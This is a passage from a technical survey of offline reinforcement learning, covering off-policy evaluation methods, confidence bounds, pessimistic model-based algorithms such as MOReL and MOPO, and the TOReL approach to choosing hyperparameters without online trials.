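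On Frozen Lake, a small grid problem, Kostrikov and Nachum's intervals contained the true value far too rarely when the log had fewer than 50 episodes. Adding copies of the data with slightly higher and lower rewards widened the intervals and largely corrected this. In continuous control tasks, some intervals were badly wrong without regularisation, while strong regularisation biased others so much that they missed the true value. An ensemble trained on the whole log without resampling also gave poor intervals, so Bayesian methods that use such an ensemble in place of the posterior may have the same problem.

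The two approaches also differ when a developer has searched for a good policy. A bootstrap bound's error rate is defined over repeated logs for one fixed policy. If the developer computes 95% bounds for ten policies and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one bound is too high is about 40%, and picking the policy with the highest bound favors policies whose bounds are too high. The exact posterior with a correct prior needs no correction for this selection.

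### Importance sampling and a guaranteed lower bound

Importance sampling avoids a dynamics model altogether. It reweights each logged return $G(\tau)$ by how much more or less likely the new policy $\pi$ was to take the logged actions than the behaviour policy $\pi_b$:

$$\hat J_{\mathrm{IS}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}G(\tau_i)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}{\pi_b(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}.$$

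The transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel in the importance weight, so a wrong model cannot bias the estimate. But the weight is a product of one ratio per step, so its variance can grow exponentially with the number of steps $T$. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the new policy takes the first with probability 0.9. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.8 or 0.2. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight is $1.64^T$. Dividing the number of trajectories by $1.64^T$ gives roughly the number of runs of the new policy that would be equally informative.

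| Steps | Largest weight | Average squared weight | Effective number out of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 | 12 | 84,000 |
| 10 | 357 | 141 | 7,100 |
| 20 | 127,000 | 19,800 | 50 |
| 50 | 5.8 trillion | 55 billion | fewer than 1 |

A 20-step trajectory that takes each action ten times has a weight of 0.00004. Most trajectories contribute almost nothing, and the estimate is usually too low until a rare trajectory with an enormous weight appears.

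In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) derive a lower bound on a policy's return that holds with the stated confidence for a log of any finite size. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and cap each weighted return at a threshold. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the policy's return. They use one twentieth of the log to choose the threshold and the rest to compute the bound.

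In a 20-step version of Mountain Car with 100,000 trajectories, the largest possible weighted return was about $10^{9.4}$, the largest observed was 316, and the average was 0.191. Two standard inequalities gave lower bounds of −5,831,000 and −129,703 for a quantity that cannot be negative. A third inequality gave a lower bound of 0.055, and the capped version gave 0.154.

Thomas and colleagues also evaluated an advertising policy in a simulator built from the data of a large company's website. Users saw up to 20 advertisements, and the return was the number of clicks. The existing policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per user and the new one 0.086. It took 2 million trajectories to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better, with a lower bound of 0.077 on its return. With 5 million, the bound rose to 0.0803. The website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, but a cooling plant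 that produces one trajectory a day could not collect millions of them.

The bound remains valid when coverage is poor. If the behaviour policy never takes some action that the new policy needs, the estimate leaves out the returns that would follow it, and the bound falls because scaled returns are never negative. However, the method requires independent trajectories and the behaviour policy's action probabilities. Hanna and colleagues point out that hospital records contain treatments but not the probabilities with which doctors chose them. They recommend model bootstrapping in that case, and also when the new policy is deterministic, because a single logged action that differs from the policy's choice reduces a trajectory's weight to zero.

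### Fitted Q-evaluation, doubly robust estimators and DICE

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. It starts from a guess and repeatedly fits a new function to the targets

$$r+\gamma\,Q_k\left(s',\pi(s')\right)$$

over all logged transitions. For the machine with 8 survivals in 10 trials, starting from zero, the successive values are 1, 1.72 and 2.24, and they converge to 3.57, the value of a machine with the observed survival rate. In small discrete problems FQE always agrees with the model of observed frequencies in this way. It needs only single transitions and no behaviour probabilities. But the action $\pi(s')$ may be absent from the log, in which case the fitted function supplies a guess that later rounds carry back to earlier states. Kostrikov and Nachum note that in a table, the initial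 values then act as an unstated prior. *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*, a 2021 paper, proves that resampling gives asymptotically correct intervals for linear functions, and *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators* (2022) gives a bootstrap algorithm for a wider class.

Doubly robust estimators start from an estimate of this kind and use importance weights only to correct its errors:

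$$\hat J_{\mathrm{DR}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat V(s_0^i)+\sum_t\gamma^t\rho_t^i\left(r_t^i+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1}^i)-\hat Q(s_t^i,a_t^i)\right)\right].$$

$\rho_t$ is the product of the probability ratios up to step $t$, and $\hat V$ is the average of $\hat Q$ over the policy's actions. The corrections average to zero if $\hat Q$ is correct, and they cancel the errors of $\hat Q$ on average if the weights are correct, so only one of the two has to be right. Thomas and Brunskill extended the idea in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, often reducing the mean squared error by orders of magnitude compared with existing methods. Hanna and colleagues bootstrapped a version with normalised weights. In CliffWorld, the wrong model made their bound worse than plain importance sampling until the log was large. With few trajectories, normalised weights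 also pull the estimate towards the behaviour policy's return. This can make a bad policy look better than it is, but is unlikely to make it look better than the behaviour policy.

DICE ("distribution correction estimation") methods replace the product of ratios with a single ratio for each state and action, $w(s,a)=d^\pi(s,a)/d^D(s,a)$. The estimated return is the average of $w(s,a)\,r$ over the log, divided by $1-\gamma$. In the example with two actions, if the actions do not affect the states, $w$ is 1.8 or 0.2 however long the run. The ratio is unknown, so DICE methods search for weights under which the policy's discounted time in each state equals the starts there plus the discounted arrivals, usually by optimising two functions against each other. These methods avoid the product's growth with the horizon, but they still depend on coverage because the largest value of $w$ is the concentrability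 coefficient.

### What the benchmarks have measured

*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le et al., 2019) made the first broad comparison of these methods. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi et al., 2021) extended the comparison to continuous control, with 10 to 96 policies per task. It measured each policy's true return over at least 1,000 episodes and scored the estimates by absolute error, by how well they ranked the policies, and by how much return a developer would lose by choosing the policy with the highest estimate.

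One group of tasks had favourable data, with broad coverage and policies trained on the same log that the estimators used. On these tasks, learned models and FQE clearly outperformed importance sampling and DICE. The other group came from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, and included narrow logs and policies trained elsewhere. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first group and 0.25 in the second. On D4RL, one version of FQE had the lowest absolute error, but importance sampling and doubly robust estimates ranked policies better. No method had a low absolute error on mazes where a simulated four-legged robot had to plan a route.

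On tasks where the best learned model did badly, it gave all policies similar values, whereas FQE severely overestimated poor policies. A developer who sees only the estimates might notice that the values are similar, but not that poor policies are overestimated.

*STITCH-OPE* (2025) compares a method based on diffusion models against FQE, doubly robust, importance-sampling and model-based estimators on three D4RL datasets, with ten policies for each. Like Fu and colleagues, it measures how accurate single estimates are and how well they rank the policies, but not whether intervals contain the true return as often as they should.

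*Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in small discrete problems. The method fits one model to the log, uses the model to simulate many new logs, and recomputes the estimate on each. In one test, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, losing 1 point per move and 50 for a fall. The evaluated policy is near-optimal, and the behaviour policy is a version of it with some random actions. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true return, followed by their average width.

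| Trajectories in the log | Logs simulated from a model | Resampled trajectories | Resampled transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72%, 687 | 93%, 944 | 99%, 2,370 |
| 100 | 86%, 96 | 99%, 67 | 100%, 264 |
| 200 | 88%, 5.6 | 94%, 5.6 | 90%, 5.5 |
| 500 | 95%, 3.5 | 93%, 3.5 | 95%, 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 94%, 2.5 | 94%, 2.5 | 95%, 2.5 |

Each percentage comes from 100 repetitions, so differences of a few points may be chance, but the 72% is well outside that range. An interval hundreds of points wide rarely misses, so the misses at 50 trajectories probably came from much narrower intervals, which would have looked informative to someone with only one log. With 500 trajectories or more, all three methods work well, but the test uses a small grid where the behaviour policy tries every action.

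Other recent work also ties the reliability of intervals to quantities that are hard to check. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) constructs intervals for the return of a single run and proves that, for large samples, their coverage falls short of the target by at most an amount that depends on errors in the estimated importance weights. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that even for linear estimators it had been unclear which measure of data coverage determines the error, and proposes a new one. For problems with a single decision, *Bayesian Inference of Contextual Bandit Policies via Empirical Likelihood* (2026) recommends Bayesian intervals over a standard likelihood-based type because the latter sometimes covered the true value too rarely.

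### Online tuning and missing warnings

Fellows and colleagues argue that off-policy evaluation methods generally need online data to calibrate their hyperparameters. They also argue that the methods' confidence intervals rest on modelling assumptions, with no principled way to detect when too little data, poor coverage or misspecification has made an estimate unreliable. They report that SOReL's average error is less than a quarter of FQE's.

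The first criticism applies most to the neural methods. Fu and colleagues, for example, tuned one estimator of the ratio $w$ on a simple task using the policies' true returns, then kept the settings for all other tasks. The criticism does not apply to the capped bound of Thomas and colleagues, whose threshold comes from the log, or to the frequency tables of Wang and colleagues, which have almost nothing to tune. Researchers are still working on tuning without online trials, as in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026).

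The second criticism is too strong for importance sampling with a guaranteed bound, which assumes nothing about the dynamics. When the log contains little relevant data, the bound becomes too low to justify deployment. The criticism is fair for the bootstrap, which can give a narrow interval because the log lacks failures or because every model has the same wrong form. The reweighted held-out error that Hanna and colleagues recommend can expose a wrong model, but it requires the behaviour policy's probabilities, and its weights grow with the horizon as importance sampling's do.

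The same objection applies to a posterior. In CliffWorld, a Bayesian who allowed only the polynomial models would also become more certain of a wrong answer as the log grew. A prior helps with failures that happen to be missing from the log, if it gives them a reasonable probability, but not with dynamics that the model class excludes.

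## MOReL and MOPO: guarantees from deliberately pessimistic models

When a developer searches for a good policy inside a learned model, the search favours actions whose value the model overestimates. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained a policy this way for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Its return was 3,656 in the learned model but only 2,810 in the real task. Pessimism means lowering the model's rewards wherever the log gives it little support, so that the return in the model becomes a lower bound on the real return. *MOReL* and *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) proposed different versions of pessimism at about the same time. Both rely on a calculation of how small prediction errors add up over a run.

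### How one-step errors add up

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's next-state probabilities are within a total variation distance $\alpha$ of the real ones for every state and action. Now run the same policy in the model and in the real environment, matching the random outcomes as closely as possible. At each step, two runs in the same state stay together with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The probability that they have separated by step $t$ is at most $1-(1-\alpha)^t$, which is no more than $t\alpha$. After that, their rewards differ by at most 1 per step, so the expected returns differ by at most

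$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,t\alpha=\frac{\gamma\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

In the simulation argument, the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, appears twice because a longer run has more steps at which an error can occur, and each error can affect more of the later rewards.

The machine that gives a reward of 1 per step while it runs comes close to this limit. Suppose it fails once in 1,000 steps, but the model's failure probability is zero, so $\alpha=0.001$.

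| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Value in the model | Real value | Error | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 9.91 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 91.0 | 9.0 | 9.9 |

A horizon ten times as long makes the error about 100 times as large.

### MOReL: ending the run where the model is unreliable

MOReL classifies every state-action pair as known or unknown. A pair is known if the developer can guarantee that the model's error there is at most $\alpha$; otherwise it is unknown, even if the model is accurate there. Known pairs keep their learned dynamics and ordinary rewards. Unknown pairs lead to an extra state called HALT, where the run stays permanently and earns the lowest possible reward at every step. In the cooling plant, setting the water to 12 °C would send the simulation to HALT, so the search would keep to temperatures between 6 and 9 °C.

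Let rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, and let $J_p(\pi)$ be a policy's return in the pessimistic model. If the distribution of starting states is known, Kidambi and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi)\ge J_p(\pi)-\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha.$$

Sending a run to HALT cannot raise its return, because no real reward is below $-R_{\max}$. The pessimistic model can therefore overestimate a policy's return only through its errors on known pairs, and the simulation argument bounds the effect of those errors. The inequality holds for every policy, including whichever one the search selects. For $R_{\max}=1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=0.001$, the developer would have to subtract 19.8 from the model's return, on a scale from −100 to 100.

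The pessimistic return can also be far too low, if the policy soon reaches an unknown pair. Allowing for errors in both directions gives a limit on the true regret of the learned policy $\hat\pi$:

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\le \epsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}+\frac{4R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{TV}(\rho_0,\hat\rho_0)+\frac{4\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha+\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T}\right].$$

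Here $\epsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$ is the shortfall from imperfect optimisation in the model, and the next term comes from estimating the starting distribution $\rho_0$. The term with $\alpha$ shrinks as the log grows if the model class contains the real dynamics, but levels off above zero if it doesn't. The developer can choose a smaller $\alpha$, but then more state-action pairs become unknown and the last term grows.

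The last term measures coverage. $T$ is the step at which the optimal policy first reaches an unknown pair in the real environment. With the same figures, the term is 121 if this happens at step 50 and 1.3 if at step 500. No algorithm can avoid such a loss in general. Kidambi and colleagues construct a chain of states in which the log lacks nearly all the actions that lead to the reward, so any learned policy must guess. The resulting regret matches their upper bound apart from constants and a logarithmic factor.

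### MOPO: a charge for uncertainty

MOPO lets the simulated run continue but reduces the reward at each step:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda u(s,a),$$

where $u(s,a)$ estimates the model's error and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. To find a sufficient penalty, Yu and colleagues consider runs that follow the learned dynamics $\hat T$ for the first $j$ steps and the real dynamics $T$ afterwards. At $j=0$ this gives the real return, and as $j$ grows it approaches the model's return $\hat J(\pi)$. Raising $j$ by one replaces a single transition, so adding up all the changes gives

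$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat T}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T}\left[V^\pi(s')\right]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}\left[V^\pi(s')\right]\right)\right].$$

The value function $V^\pi$ belongs to the real environment and is unknown, but for rewards between 0 and 1 it must lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. The difference inside the sum is then at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the total variation distance between $\hat T$ and $T$. If $u(s,a)$ is at least that distance for every state and action, setting $\lambda=\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ guarantees that

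$$J(\pi)\ge\tilde J(\pi),$$

where $\tilde J$ is the return with penalised rewards. Nothing further needs subtracting, because the penalty already covers the model's error. If rewards can be as low as −1, $\lambda$ has to be twice as large, a factor missing from Yu and colleagues' formula.

This penalty is severe, since $\lambda$ is 99 at $\gamma=0.99$. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 0.9 per step with warm water and 0.7 with cold water, and its error for cold water is negligible. Warm water scores higher in the penalised model only if $u$ is below about 0.002, so the developer must be able to guarantee the predicted probabilities to within 0.2 percentage points.

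Yu and colleagues also prove that the policy with the best penalised return satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)\ge\max_\pi\left[J(\pi)-2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\right],$$

where $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the discounted sum of $u$ along the policy's simulated runs. The factor of 2 appears because the model may underrate a good policy before the penalty lowers its return again. If some policy has $u=0.0001$ at every step, the learned policy's real return is at most about 2 points lower. Compared with MOReL, Yu and colleagues see an advantage in letting a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states.

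*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the original analyses of MOReL and MOPO both assume a known reward function, and gives a new proof for a version of MOReL that also learns the rewards.

### What the log must cover

MOReL and MOPO need a separate error guarantee for each state and action. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) instead assumes a class of candidate models that contains the real one. Its algorithm, CPPO, keeps every model whose predictions on the log are close to those of the best-fitting model. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return $L(\pi)$ over those models.

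If the real model is among them, $L(\pi)\le J(\pi)$ for every policy. For any comparator policy $\pi_c$, it follows that

$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi_c)-L(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi_c)-L(\pi_c).$$

The second step holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest worst-case return. The final expression depends only on the comparator, so the log has to cover only that policy well, not every policy the search might try. Estimates for poorly covered policies may be much too low, but an overestimate cannot cause the search to select one.

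With $n$ logged transitions and a finite class $\mathcal{P}$ of models, the guarantee holds with probability $1-\delta$:

$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{c}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi_c}\ln(c'|\mathcal{P}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The coefficient $C_{\pi_c}$ is the largest ratio, over wrong models in the class, of squared error along the comparator's path to squared error on the log. It never exceeds the concentrability coefficient and can be much smaller. In the cooling plant, it is finite for policies that stay between 6 and 9 °C. If the class allows both strong and weak coils, it is infinite for a warm-water policy, because the wrong hypothesis fits the log perfectly. CPPO is then guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best cold-water policy, but the guarantee does not bound how much better a warm-water policy might be.

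The constants $c$ and $c'$ are unspecified. Even if both were 1, the bound would be 130 with a million transitions, a million candidate models, $C_{\pi_c}=10$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.99$, while the difference it bounds cannot exceed 100. Reducing the bound to 5 would take about 670 million transitions.

Later theory reduces the dependence on the horizon. *Model-Based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies the same kind of algorithm when the total reward of a run lies between 0 and 1 and the dynamics are the same at every step. Its bound has no explicit horizon factor and is smaller when the comparator's return varies little between runs. The bound still requires a model class that contains the real model and a log that covers the comparator.

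### A guarantee averaged over the prior

Finding the worst model for every policy is computationally difficult, so Uehara and Sun also propose PS-PO, an algorithm with no penalty. It starts with a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random. In each round it draws a new model from the posterior and raises the probability of actions that do better than the current policy in that model. The sampled models agree where the log has plenty of data and differ elsewhere, so the policy cannot keep exploiting one model's mistake.

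The proof compares the policy with $L(\pi)$, which the algorithm never computes. Given the log, the real environment and a posterior sample have the same distribution, so their best policies have the same expected $L$. This shared distribution is also why the exact posterior is immune to selection, as described earlier. The resulting bound applies to regret averaged over environments drawn from the prior and logs drawn from those environments, so regret can still be large in an improbable environment, such as the building with weak coils.

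Averaging does not remove the need for coverage either. The limit contains the mean coefficient of the optimal policy over all environments in the prior, which is infinite if any environment with positive prior probability has an infinite coefficient. The theorem also concerns the best policy from all the rounds, which a developer could not identify offline, although the proof works equally well for a round picked at random.

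Nguyen-Tang and Arora, in *On Sample-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a weak form of guarantee and consider the method limited to small problems. They sample value functions instead of models and obtain a worst-case result, but their prior favours low values, which reintroduces pessimism.

### Why the bounds do not give a number to act on

A valid $u$ must bound the model's error even for states and actions that are missing from the log. If the cooling model assumes strong coils but the log is also consistent with weak ones, $u$ must be at least 0.6 at 12 °C, the gap between a 90% and a 30% chance of cool rooms. The disagreement among five networks that all predict 90% would be zero, which is too low.

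The practical algorithms replace the guaranteed error bound with quantities neural networks can produce. Kidambi and colleagues train four networks and treat a state-action pair as unknown if any two predictions differ by more than a threshold. Yu and colleagues train seven, keep the five that best predict held-out transitions, and use the largest standard deviation any of them predicts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MOPO's penalty as typically based on ensemble disagreement, but the original version uses predicted noise, which mainly measures aleatoric uncertainty, so it can penalise a naturally variable state even after years of data. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees".

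A heuristic penalty can still improve the policy. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, a simulated cheetah had to learn to jump using data recorded while it ran. The average return was 4,017 with the noise penalty, 3,577 with a disagreement penalty and −981 with no penalty. On a standard running dataset, all three reached about 6,400. These tests measured the learned policies' real returns, not whether the penalised return is a lower bound.

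Kidambi and colleagues did compare the two returns for MOReL. On four locomotion tasks, the pessimistic return tracked the real one and never greatly exceeded it. They then varied the threshold on Hopper, expressing it as a multiple of the largest disagreement found in the log:

| Threshold | Return in the pessimistic model | Real return | Model minus real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 | −767 |
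| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 | −765 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 | −285 |
| 1 | 3,543 | 3,596 | −52 |
| 5 | 3,246 | 3,028 | +218 |
| No pessimism | 3,656 | 2,810 | +846 |

The model's return is a lower bound for the four strictest settings but not for the other two. A developer who saw only the second column could not tell where this changes, and choosing the highest figure would give the worst overestimate. In this test, runs ended at unknown pairs with no negative reward. Ending a run this way is pessimistic only when continuing would earn positive reward. In the cooling plant, where every reward is negative, ending the run early would raise the estimated return.

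Both groups chose hyperparameters using runs on the real task. Kidambi and colleagues recommend more pessimism if the model's return is well above the real return. Yu and colleagues tried several penalties and simulated run lengths for each dataset and reported the best final performance. Their simulated runs lasted only one or five steps on the standard datasets, so training did not produce a simulated return for a complete run.

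The theorems cannot replace this tuning, because their constants are unknown. For example, Kidambi and colleagues prove that, in discrete problems and given enough data, MOReL's policy will be at least about as good as the behaviour policy. If the rarest logged state-action pair takes up 0.1% of the behaviour policy's time and $\delta=0.05$, this result requires about $C \times 10$ million independent trajectories, where $C$ is an unspecified constant. It then holds with probability $1-C\delta$, which is also unknown because it depends on $C$.

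### Pessimistic methods since 2020

The original scores are now of historical interest. On twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, MOReL averaged 64 and MOPO 37. On a Hopper dataset that included expert runs, MOPO scored 24, while plain imitation scored 112. Yu and colleagues' theory suggests that the learned policy should do at least about as well as the behaviour policy if the error estimate is accurate and the search succeeds. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) likewise reports that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance when the log contains expert behaviour.

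Later work keeps the basic idea but changes the uncertainty measures and the models. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), Lu and colleagues tested several other ensemble heuristics within MOPO in 2022. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with a different policy-learning algorithm, PPO, for use on real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends simulated runs when they enter unreliable regions, and shows that this amounts to planning in a model like MOReL's.

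Instead of a reward penalty, Fellows and colleagues use a limit on regret that depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real dynamics to the model's, averaged over the posterior. They concede that pessimistic methods can outperform SOReL on standard benchmarks, but attribute this to heuristics tailored to those datasets, which have limited coverage and little variety in behaviour.

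## TOReL: choosing an algorithm's settings without online trials

SOReL trains a policy in an ensemble of dynamics models, then runs it in the same models and uses the median return, together with the range of returns, as its forecast. Developers who use other algorithms often have dozens of policies trained with different settings, and they have to choose one before they can predict its return. Fellows and colleagues propose TOReL ("tuning for offline reinforcement learning") to make this choice. TOReL only has to rank a good policy first, which it can do even if every predicted return is wrong.

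Suppose a developer compares three policies using a model of the cooling plant that overestimates the cost of electricity. The figures are invented.

| Policy | Estimated return | Real return | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 95 | −35 |
| B | 68 | 104 | −36 |
| C | 81 | 112 | −31 |

Every estimate is more than 30 points too low, but the developer still picks the best policy because the errors are similar. Let $e_i=\hat J_i-J_i$ be the error for policy $i$. If policy $k$ has the highest estimate and policy $b$ the highest real return, then $\hat J_k\ge\hat J_b$, and so

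$$J_b-J_k\le e_k-e_b.$$

The loss from a wrong choice cannot exceed the largest difference between two errors, which is 5 points here.

Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether a policy is worth deploying. If the building's operators currently get a return of 105, policy C would be an improvement, but its estimated return of 81 makes it look worse. Rankings can also be wrong when the model's error differs between policies. A model that wrongly assumes strong coils overestimates only the policies that use warm water, and may rank the worst of them first. In the worst case, ranking policies is as hard as predicting their returns, because a method that could always pick the better of two policies could also narrow down a policy's return by bisection, comparing it with alternatives whose returns are known.

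### How online trials enter offline results

Jackson and colleagues found online tuning in many papers. They class it as one of three departures from strict zero-shot deployment, along with switching between policies after deployment and fine-tuning one policy on new data. Researchers who tune online also tend to assume that they can estimate each policy's return accurately, however many episodes that takes. The published score then shows what the algorithm can do with unlimited testing.

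Using different settings for each task involves further hidden online trials. ReBRAC, which penalises departures from the logged actions in both its policy and its value estimates, has different published settings for each D4RL dataset. Jackson and colleagues argue that an algorithm tuned this way is in effect a different method on every task. They define a method as an algorithm plus a fixed range for each hyperparameter. They also mention that their code, like that of earlier model-based methods, contains the real task's rule for ending an episode, which an offline developer might not know.

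Tuning can greatly affect regret. A 2025 version of Fellows and colleagues' paper reports normalised regret, where 0 means no regret. On hopper-medium, a D4RL log from a moderately good Hopper policy, ReBRAC's regret averaged 0.467 over all settings but was 0.053 with the best one. A developer therefore learns little from the best setting's result about the policy they would get without online trials.

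### Selection by fitted Q-evaluation

Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out a workflow that later work still follows. The developer trains policies with different settings, computes a statistic for each from the log, and runs the top few in the real environment. One possible statistic comes from the critic, the value function that the algorithm learned during training. But a critic's scale can depend on the settings under comparison. ReBRAC's critic, for example, includes a penalty whose strength is one of the hyperparameters. The alternative is to train a new critic $Q$ for each finished policy by fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) and average it over the starting states in the log:

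$$\hat V(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[Q(s_0,\pi(s_0))\right].$$

According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this statistic was good enough for selection when the algorithm kept its policies close to the logged behaviour. Fellows and colleagues object that it substantially overestimated returns in most domains, although overestimation does not necessarily change how policies rank. A more serious difficulty is that FQE has its own hyperparameters. *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee* (2022) points out that choosing them is another selection problem, not obviously easier than the first, and derives four methods for it. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) proposes further algorithms for choosing between evaluators.

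### How TOReL scores a policy

TOReL replaces the new critic with simulated runs:

1. Fit an ensemble of dynamics models to the log. For the D4RL tasks, Fellows and colleagues train ten networks and keep the eight that best predict held-out transitions.
2. Tune the ensemble's settings to minimise the estimated posterior information loss (PIL), which is the posterior-average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real dynamics to the model's. The estimate is the sum of the error on held-out data and the disagreement between networks.
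3. Train one policy for each combination of the algorithm's settings.
4. Run each policy in environments sampled from the ensemble, and take the median return.
5. Select the policy with the highest median.

ReBRAC and IQL (implicit Q-learning, which learns values only from logged actions) train without a dynamics model, so TOReL builds one just to score them. SOReL also requires error and disagreement to contribute about equally to the PIL, but TOReL drops this requirement for a model that it uses only for scoring. MOPO and MOReL already have an ensemble of dynamics models, which TOReL tunes as SOReL would.

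Fellows and colleagues do not claim that the median accurately estimates these policies' returns, because the policies are usually neither Bayes-optimal nor robust to model uncertainty. This would not matter with an exact posterior and a correct prior, because the posterior mean return would then be unbiased for any policy. But an ensemble has errors, and a SOReL policy is better prepared for them because it has trained in all of the ensemble's models and learned actions that work despite their differences. An IQL policy has had no such training, so a small modelling error may take it to simulated states where it does badly and which it would never reach in reality. If this lowers all the candidates' scores by similar amounts, their ranking stays the same.

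For MOPO and MOReL, the risk is that scores are too high, because the ensemble that scores a policy may also have trained it.

Ranking policies by their median return can favor one that often fails, whichever algorithm is used. A policy that earns 100 in 60% of runs and nothing in the rest has a median return of 100 and a mean of 60. TOReL would rank it above a policy that always earns 90.

### Correlation with real returns

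Fellows and colleagues tested 28 combinations of algorithm and dataset. All four algorithms ran on six locomotion datasets, three from D4RL and three recorded in the Brax simulator. IQL and ReBRAC also ran on Pen and Hammer, two tasks for a robotic hand. For each combination, they measured the correlation between TOReL's score and the real return across the settings. They counted 18 of the 28 correlations as strong and positive, meaning above 0.5 and significant at the 5% level.

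| Algorithm | Settings listed | Strong positive correlations | Correlations on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 9 | 2 of 8 | 0.00 to 0.32 |
| ReBRAC | 56 | 7 of 8 | 0.30 |
| MOPO | 6 | 4 of 6 | −0.68 and 0.02 |
| MOReL | 24 | 5 of 6 | −0.53 |

The correlation of −0.68 for MOPO on the Brax walker could be chance because it comes from at most six settings. The correlation of −0.53 for MOReL on walker2d-medium-replay is statistically significant, so higher scores there went with lower real returns. One of IQL's two successes is marginal, with a correlation of 0.65 over nine settings, which gives a p-value of about 0.06. The 2025 version lists it as 0.057 and the current one as 0.05. Without this success, the total is 17. For ReBRAC on two of the datasets, the printed p-values are consistent with about seven or eight settings, not the 56 listed.

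Ten of the combinations, IQL and ReBRAC on each of five D4RL datasets, allow a comparison with off-policy evaluation. TOReL had a strong positive correlation on six, FQE on four, the doubly robust estimator and importance sampling on one each, and Dual DICE on none. The settings TOReL chose also performed at least as well in the real tasks as the best settings chosen by the other methods.

TOReL's lead over FQE in this count is small. Without the marginal IQL result, TOReL leads five to four, and the remaining difference comes from ReBRAC on hopper-medium, where TOReL's correlation was 0.98 and FQE's was 0.27. On three of the four tasks where both had strong correlations, FQE's was slightly higher. The evaluators used settings published by Fu and colleagues, so further tuning might have improved their results. Importance sampling did worst on Pen and Hammer, where its correlation for ReBRAC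 was −0.66, meaning its ranking was largely backwards.

### How many online trials TOReL saves

Jackson and colleagues' online tuner is a bandit algorithm, which treats each policy as a slot machine with unknown average winnings. After $t$ episodes in total, it next tests the policy with the largest value of

$$\bar x_i+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar x_i$ is the policy's average return so far, $n_i$ is its number of episodes, and $c$ sets how strongly the tuner favours policies it has rarely tested. Fellows and colleagues ran it on the ReBRAC policies and counted the online samples it needed to match TOReL's choice:

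| Task | Online samples needed |
|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 16,000 |
| Hopper | 36,000 |
| Pen | 7,700 |
| Hammer | 5,000 |
| Walker2d | Not matched within the budget |

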